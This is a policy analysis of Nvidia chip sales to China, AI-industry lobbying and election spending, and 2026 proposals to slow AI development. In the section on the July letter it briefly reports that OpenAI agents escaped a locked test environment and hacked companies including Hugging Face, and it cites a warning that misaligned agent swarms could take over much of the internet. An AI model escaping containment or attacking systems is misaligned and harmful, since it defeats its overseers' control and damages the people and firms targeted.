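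Each H200 sold to China must first go to the United States for inspection, and Nvidia pays a 25 percent tariff on it there. Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. The sales would probably still be very profitable. At Nvidia's average gross margin of about 75 percent, a chip that sells for $20,000 costs $5,000 to supply. A tariff on the full price would take another $5,000 and leave $10,000.

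Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, but none had shipped. They cite records that a House committee chair released. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

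Sales rose to $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter that ended in October. On November 17, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no further shipments. She gave no reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

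### The controls in December 2026

Chinese developers can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Nvidia benefits indirectly from these rentals because it sells chips to the data centers that rent them out.

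On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to supply chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, counted across linked sites, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

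The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report on the chips' use. It also formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most countries. Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" in January 2025, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

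| What a Chinese company wants | US position in early December 2026 | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Most gaming and workstation chips | No license needed | Sales continue |
| H200 chips | License, US inspection and 25% tariff | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Blackwell and Rubin, the newest generations | Banned | Officials are investigating smuggling |
| Large-scale remote access abroad | License needed | Existing operators are in the 90-day period |

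The administration had approved more than a thousand times as many chips for direct sale as a Chinese company can now use remotely without anyone needing a license. The security logic is hard to see, because remote access is easier to reverse than a sale.

Congress may settle the matter by law. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access to chips, and lawmakers want to attach chip restrictions to the annual defense act. Under one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could neither buy the most advanced chips nor use them remotely, and the ban would be permanent. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, support adding some form of chip restrictions.

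### How the Megaspeed case changed the politics

Much of this pressure came from a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that is a major Nvidia customer. US agencies are investigating whether it diverted restricted chips to China. In late October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies the spying allegation. Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

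Huang resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed it to. On the day he returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the department asked for its records, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

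The remote-access rule also came out that month, but the case probably did more to speed it up than to cause it. The House bill on the subject dates from 2025, and Nvidia had already told data center operators in early November to get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies, as Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports.

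The clearest effect was more scrutiny from Congress. Huang answered questions from House members for more than 11 hours on December 1 and from the Senate Banking Committee two days later. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have promised further investigations. Nvidia has created a board committee on export controls and a chief compliance officer post.

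### Huang's argument

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that America must win the global AI competition. He argued that the country benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and can buy more of them than anyone else.

The case for selling to China depends on software. Programmers who build AI systems on Nvidia chips use Nvidia's programming tools, and they would have to rewrite and retest much of their work to switch to another company's chips. As long as Chinese programmers use Nvidia's tools, Chinese chip makers such as Huawei struggle to find customers. If Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, those programmers have to make Huawei's chips work. Huawei then earns money to improve its chips and can offer other countries a tested alternative. Nvidia claims in its filing that this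 has begun, and that its exclusion from China has helped competitors attract developers and customers worldwide.

Beijing's behavior supports part of this argument. It tells Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, presumably because it believes that depending on them is dangerous. But this policy also makes dependence harder to achieve. If China buys American chips only until its own are good enough, sales would help its AI developers in the meantime and wouldn't stop Huawei.

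Huang also wanted permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration refused. He argues that Americans should have better chips than China does, but that doesn't determine how good a chip must be for the United States to withhold it.

### The reply from Anthropic and Congress

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued the opposite in a January 2025 essay. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips to build and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if export controls kept China from getting that many chips, the United States and its allies could take a lead that might last. A year later he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

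Much of the disagreement is about timing. Selling chips to China helps its AI developers within months, but the benefit Huang describes, a weaker Huawei, would take years to appear. People who expect the decisive period to be over by 2028 should therefore worry most about the chips, while those who expect decades of ordinary competition have more reason to care about who supplies the world's programmers.

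The two companies have also disagreed about the facts of chip smuggling. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed this as "tall tales". Huang has since told senators that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he did not endorse Anthropic's examples.

Members of Congress put more weight on military use. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Nvidia of selling nearly a million advanced chips to China, including to military companies. If she meant the 2026 licenses, that is the number of chips approved for sale, and Nvidia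 shipped far fewer. She also accused Huang of lobbying to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defense bill.

The controls seem to hold China back, as the USCC found. A former OpenAI researcher claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with banned Blackwell chips. If he is right, the chips matter a great deal to Chinese developers, but a ban on sales does not reliably keep them out of China.

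### Who would profit

Nvidia benefits from the success of Chinese AI developers as well as from selling chips to China. In its filing, Nvidia warns that restrictions on supporting Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, could hurt its business. Companies around the world run those models on Nvidia chips, so a popular Chinese model can increase Nvidia's sales outside China too.

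Unlike Nvidia, Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting chip sales to China, even if it sells nothing to the Pentagon. It competes with free Chinese models, and Chinese labs with fewer chips will probably release weaker models or release them later. Export controls may also leave more chips for American labs.

Still, some of Anthropic's behavior is hard to explain by profit. It stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. When he made the North Korea comparison, Nvidia was a supplier to Anthropic and had recently agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it, so attacking Nvidia publicly carried some risk. Huang's record includes no similar case, because the policy he recommends would also earn Nvidia more.

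### Trade and pace

A slowdown in frontier AI development could cost Nvidia far more than the chip controls do. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2027, 93 percent of its total revenue. If a slowdown cut data center revenue by a tenth, the company would lose $10.8 billion a quarter, more than four times its licensed Hopper sales to China in the same period. By July it had committed $279 billion to secure supplies and manufacturing capacity, and it would have to honor much of that even if demand fell. Huang opposes a slowdown, which is consistent with Nvidia's financial interest.

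Nvidia can favor free trade with China and oppose slower AI development, while Anthropic can accept slower development and oppose the trade. Calling either company a hawk or a dove therefore describes only half of its position. A deal that gave China more chips in return for limits on training would give each company something it wants and something it has argued against.

Verified limits would create another problem for Nvidia, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are and mandatory tracking features could help them. Nvidia objects to such mandates in its filing because it says they could create security weaknesses and reduce demand. It notes that American proposals for tracking mandates led Beijing to question publicly whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities, which discouraged Chinese buyers. Since the Megaspeed case, Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers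 to verify the location of its chips, so it may find a government requirement harder to oppose.

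## Lobbying and election money that invokes China

Nvidia cites competition with China as a reason to let it sell chips there, and OpenAI has cited it as a reason to shield AI companies from American state laws. In March 2025, in comments to the White House on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with overly burdensome state rules. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife later gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates for Congress who want one light national law in place of the states' rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates.

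### The claim that regulation would let China win

The argument is that a rule slows American developers while Chinese developers carry on, that the American lead is small enough for the delay to matter, and that losing the lead would do more harm than the rule prevents.

The strength of the argument that regulation would let China catch up depends on the rule. Suppose American labs lead by six months. A law requiring them to test each new model for 30 days before release would leave them about five months ahead, or more if they tested one model while training the next. A law that only required them to publish their safety plans would barely delay them. A one-year pause would put them six months behind if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed.

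Other companies drew different conclusions from the same rivalry. In its comments on the Action Plan, Google also asked for federal law to override state rules and complained that export controls burdened American cloud companies. Anthropic asked for more government action, including tighter chip controls and federal testing of models for national security risks.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A paper published that year by the Senate Commerce Committee said the United States "must beat China in the AI race". It presented a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command-and-control policies", leaving out milder options such as requiring companies to report accidents. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the pro-Trump group Building America's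 Future ran a national television ad on the issue and argued that separate state rules would cede innovation to China.

Apart from any concern about China, there is a reasonable case for a single national law, since a small company would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed a national standard, so overriding state laws now would leave very little in their place. Anthropic's Amodei has called the approach "too blunt".

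People in the industry have said that the China argument persuades politicians. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulation change their tone when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". The magazine also reported that Meta had put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, which ran ads calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Some of that money probably paid for other causes, because the group had earlier fought antitrust bills. In May 2025 the group released a television ad saying that America "can't lose this race to China", according to Axios (2025).

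### Leading the Future's donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. By the end of March 2026 it had reported raising $75.5 million, $75 million of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

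Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both OpenAI and Anduril, so its founders have money in frontier AI and in weapons. OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity, but much of their wealth presumably depends on the company.

The link to Palantir is weaker. NOTUS reported that the super PAC listed Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, among its main donors in 2025. He is not among the top donors in Transformer's tracker, where the smallest gift is $100,000 from Perplexity, so he either gave no more than that directly or gave to another part of the network. Lonsdale also left Palantir in 2009, so his support is weak evidence of the company's aims.

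The network says it has raised much more money than its filings show. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs' filings show $80.8 million, according to a tracker from the newsletter Citation Needed. The remaining $59 million or so may consist of pledges and money given to Build American AI, a nonprofit in the network that does not have to name its donors.

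*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the Brockmans backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

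### China in the advertising

One of the network's first two candidate ads, in December 2025, supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas. It did not mention AI but praised him for "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The other ad attacked Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Later ads criticized Bores, a former Palantir employee, over the company's work for immigration enforcement, a theme that suited Manhattan Democrats better than competition with China would have.

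The network seems to choose whatever message will persuade the voters it is targeting. Invoking China helps in Republican primaries and in Congress, where national security matters, but the network does not need to do so elsewhere.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Some articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". One post was marked as an ad and named Build American AI, but most disclosed no sponsor, so it is unclear who paid for the posts about chips.

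### The groups on the other side

Public First, Leading the Future's main rival, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set it up in late 2025. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei personally gave $1 million.

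*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. The condition has limited practical effect because if Anthropic pays for a group's research and issue ads, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

The table uses the results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

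| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races then uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals are lower if they include only what the groups reported spending for or against federal candidates. By October 20, the Leading the Future network had reported about $34 million and the groups favoring safeguards $39 million, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays CNBC's figures. Guardrails Alliance, one of several smaller safety groups that joined late, spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

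Safety advocates also invoke China. Public First Action lists export controls on AI chips among its priorities. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers group 80,000 Hours, argued after the election that China may already be stealing model weights from American companies. He suggested that Congress could require companies to fix this before training more powerful models, which would make the threat from China a reason for restraint. He also wants tighter chip controls, partly because he thinks they would give the United States more leverage if it ever sought an AI treaty with China.

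### Lobbying reports and what they leave out

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The 2024 reports show how much five of them spent before the Action Plan and the fight over state laws.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million |
| Palantir | $5.8 million |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million |
| Anthropic | $720,000 |
| Nvidia | $640,000 |

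Meta spent far more than the other four combined, but it also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and competition law. Nvidia's total doesn't cover most of Huang's campaign to sell chips to China, which came later. Leading the Future later spent about as much against Bores alone as Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2024.

A lobbying report lists the bills and subjects a company discussed, but it need not give the company's position. Two companies can list the same bill on chip exports when one supports it and the other opposes it. The reports also omit a good deal of influence. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying for the company generally doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can have dinner with the president without registering. Palantir's foundation and the company's hiring of former officials don't count as lobbying either.

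Election filings also have gaps. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting. The filings show payments to these corporations, but the public can't readily see who received the money next. The Innovation Council, a separate group promoting Trump's AI agenda, announced a $100 million campaign and does not plan to name its donors, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*.

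The major donors also gave elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Leading the Future received less than half of that. The rest may also have bought goodwill on AI policy, but the filings do not record donors' motives.

### What the money achieved in 2026

Leading the Future's 41 winners make its record look better than it was, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. In the network's biggest effort in a competitive race, two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline",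 according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, another Republican the network supported, was in one of the two uncalled races, and Democrats took that seat too.

Much of this was due to a national swing to the Democrats, who won at least 250 House seats and will hold 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

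The Bores race is a better test of the effect of money, since both networks spent heavily in a Democratic primary. Bores lost 39 percent to 35 percent, although AI money supporting him was almost twice the amount opposing him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore saw one opponent replaced by another, though its attack on Bores may still have discouraged other politicians from writing AI laws.

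The politicians it supported also did not always agree with it. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who nevertheless backed state AI rules. It also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a House Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public opinion had been against the industry's position from the start. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran that survey with Eric Schmidt's SCSP, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate support for going slower. A year later, 52 percent of registered voters told CNBC's pollsters that companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32 percent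 disagreed. Neither question covered what people would want if China did not slow down, the trade-off the industry's argument depends on.

### From blocking a bill to blocking a treaty

The groups that lost these races can still block legislation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. If all 100 senators voted and all 56 Democrats supported a treaty on verified limits, it would still need 11 Republican votes. A lobby could defeat the treaty by keeping 34 senators opposed, which is much easier than winning a national argument about AI.

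The lobby would have fewer opportunities to block other forms of détente, because a president can set up an incident channel or make a pledge about nuclear launches without a Senate vote, and can loosen many export controls through the Commerce Department unless Congress forbids it.

None of the candidate spending described here was about an agreement with Beijing. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" in the United States, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The group's donors might well oppose an agreed slowdown too, since it would delay development. But their case against domestic rules, like Karp's case against pausing, assumes that China carries on while America holds back. To argue against a treaty, they would have to claim that China would cheat.

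## How companies answered the slowdown proposals and US–China talks of 2026

AI companies said a lot about the 2026 proposals to slow AI down but hardly anything about the US–China talks. On July 28, employees of the leading American AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. By the end of November, the heads of several labs had called for a slower pace, and Washington and Beijing had opened talks about AI, in which neither government promised to slow down.

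### The July letter

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a request for "an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The 1,134 people who had signed at launch worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and some were chief executives or chief scientists. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their reason, which was that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

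The letter did not commit anyone to a delay. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers asked for ways to coordinate later and did not call for a change of pace in July. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers had the political climate in mind. The Trump administration had been restricting new models for two months with few published rules, and had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

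Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem the signers described a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each have a new model ready. If both rush to release, each loses an expected $4 billion to accidents and lawsuits. If both wait, each loses $2 billion in delayed sales. If only one waits, it loses $7 billion because its customers leave, while the other gains $1 billion. Each lab does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and lose $4 billion each instead of $2 billion. A rule requiring both to wait would leave both better off, so a lab can sincerely ask for such a law while still rushing its own releases.

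A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After the breach, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had been a leading advocate of faster AI, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12 and called for an immediate slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outsiders to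 confirm that they had.

His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

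*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, explains what that last step means for China. Amodei described four levels of agreement. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the highest is a full pause. He also suggested, in a single sentence, sharing incident data with Beijing.

Amodei gave more space to holding China back. He wanted the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted better protection against model theft and unauthorized distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his overriding condition that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake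 the United States and its allies.

Anthropic had made these demands before it called for a slowdown. Testifying for the company in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power.

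Amodei combined the slowdown with controls because China could pass the United States if only the United States slowed down enough to gain two years. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that this calculation is too pessimistic, because Chinese labs gain a lot from copying American labs' proven methods and training on their models' outputs. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American labs to follow. If American labs withheld each model from the public for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

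Restricting how American labs build models would shrink their lead more, but perhaps less than one would expect. If each step up in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a lab that gave up half its computing power would fall about 0.3 of a step behind. These estimates come from one analysis, and spies or leaks could still help China. If the estimates are roughly right, the United States could slow down without an agreement with Beijing, which weakens the claim that regulation would give China the lead.

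In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees little reason to assume that Washington would still control it.

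The New Indian Express compares the plan with a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. The outcome depends on the gap between the rivals, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the chance that there is no prize at all. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both countries pause.
- Both race.
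- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up.

The columnist thinks Amodei is preparing for the last outcome and trying to prevent it with export controls. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, but a shortage of chips does not have that effect. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore do more for a joint slowdown than tighter controls. However, the model also includes the gap between the rivals, which chips affect.

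Compliance with Amodei's proposed speed limit would also be hard to verify. He cited the Cold War's SALT agreements as an example, but they limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data center where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

### Two governments that would talk but not slow down

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Portuguese in Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'*, 2026). Amodei said in an interview the same day that the hardest dilemma in his plan was the possibility that China would not slow down. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Trump asked on September 14 when industry leaders had ever sought regulation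 that would bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

Beijing rejected the proposal too. China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as the US government's view, calling it further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. The state-run *Global Times* compared the plan to a Cold War playbook. It quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Most of these objections concern the controls and the lead, so they do not show that Beijing would refuse an equal slowdown, though China did not offer one.

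The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk about AI. On September 25, after Trump and Xi met at the White House, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The Americans called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the administration's new name for AI, while China's statement called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

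Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

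Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so the public record of it is Bessent's account. That account has at least two versions. In one, people must take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, a person must be involved before any major military operation begins. A drone that picks its own target after an officer has ordered the attack would satisfy the second but might violate the first.

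Both versions are broader than the 2024 nuclear pledge. Yet on September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report on the Shenzhen agreement. The Pentagon evidently did not expect human control to mean fewer autonomous weapons.

Bessent denied that the understanding would affect competition. He said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay at the frontier, which is close to the opposite of a slowdown. He also promised "proper chip restrictions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump sounded slightly more open to regulation. He announced "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules that would not destroy trillions of dollars in value.

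By early December, Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up an incident channel, planned to share testing practices and reached an oral understanding on human control. Neither had agreed to slow frontier development or accept verified limits. The United States had also tightened its chip controls in some respects.

### What each company said

Altman agreed with Amodei that AI developers needed to pace frontier development, and said people at OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised to let independent evaluators into the company. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists Microsoft among companies whose proposals for government intervention are less detailed than Amodei's, but does not give Microsoft's view on pace.

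The table lists company responses to the slowdown proposals and to the US–China talks separately. "None reported" means that press coverage of the debate includes no statement from the company, but it could still support or oppose either one privately.

| Company or executive | Position on a slowdown | Date and source | Position on the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For slower progress, with rivals bound too; against a full pause | Amodei's essays, September 12 and November 30 | None reported, though Amodei had already proposed sharing incident data |
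| OpenAI | Altman agrees with pacing | September 2026, The Indian Express | None reported |
| Elon Musk | Agrees with Amodei | By September 16, WLRN | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis | Agrees with Amodei | By September 16, WLRN | None reported |
| Microsoft | Has proposals for regulation; no view on pace reported | By November 30, Common Dreams | None reported |
| Meta | Wang urges labs to leave the "default path", without proposing a limit | November 22, VOA | None reported |
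| Nvidia | Against; Huang says America must win the AI competition | Huang's Senate statement, December 3 | None reported |
| Palantir | Karp accepts regulation only "in a way where we win" | Fox Business interview, July 2026 | None reported |
| Anduril | None reported | | None reported |
| Scale AI | None reported | | None reported |

Altman came closest to commenting on a deal between the two presidents. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded indirectly to Trump's refusal by holding out the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was talking about the slowdown, in September, before the governments announced the dialogue.

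The companies had little reason to break their silence about the talks. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods would place little burden on most of them, so they had no strong reason to object, and praise could annoy customers or officials who dislike dealing with Beijing. Some executives can also speak to the president directly. Jensen Huang, for example, was present at the Trump–Xi summits in May and September.

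### Palantir's answer

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has said that he would favor a pause if the United States had no adversaries. His objection is narrower than Huang's because he accepts that the technology may be dangerous enough to stop. Taken literally, his position should also make him open to a verified agreement that bound China. He would still have to believe that inspectors could catch cheating, and the United States would still have other adversaries.

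Karp prefers to restrain AI companies through liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. Companies decide how to prevent harm and pay damages if they fail. This approach also requires no agreement with China. But courts act only after the damage is done, and no company could pay for the catastrophe that Amodei fears. Liability suits Palantir fairly well because the labs that train the models would probably be the main targets, though Palantir could face lawsuits over how its software uses those models.

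The two men agree more than their reputations suggest. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, but he disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, was harsher than Karp and spoke of a "coup". The word is hard to defend as a description of Amodei's legislative plan, because Amodei asked elected lawmakers to let the government block his own company's models. It fits his second step better, in which private companies would agree among themselves how fast an important technology should advance, though he said some forms of coordination would need government support.

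### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf did not want the industry to regulate itself. Others read the September essay as marketing for the share offering. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a similar point, observing that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

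Critics can point to the timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown. He did not support the pause that researchers proposed in 2023, when OpenAI led the field, and he began asking for a slowdown when Anthropic was at or near the front. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That explanation is plausible, and the Hugging Face attack was new evidence. But commercial interest would have led to the same change of position, so the timing does not show which explanation is correct.

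On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- Labs would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
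- A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.
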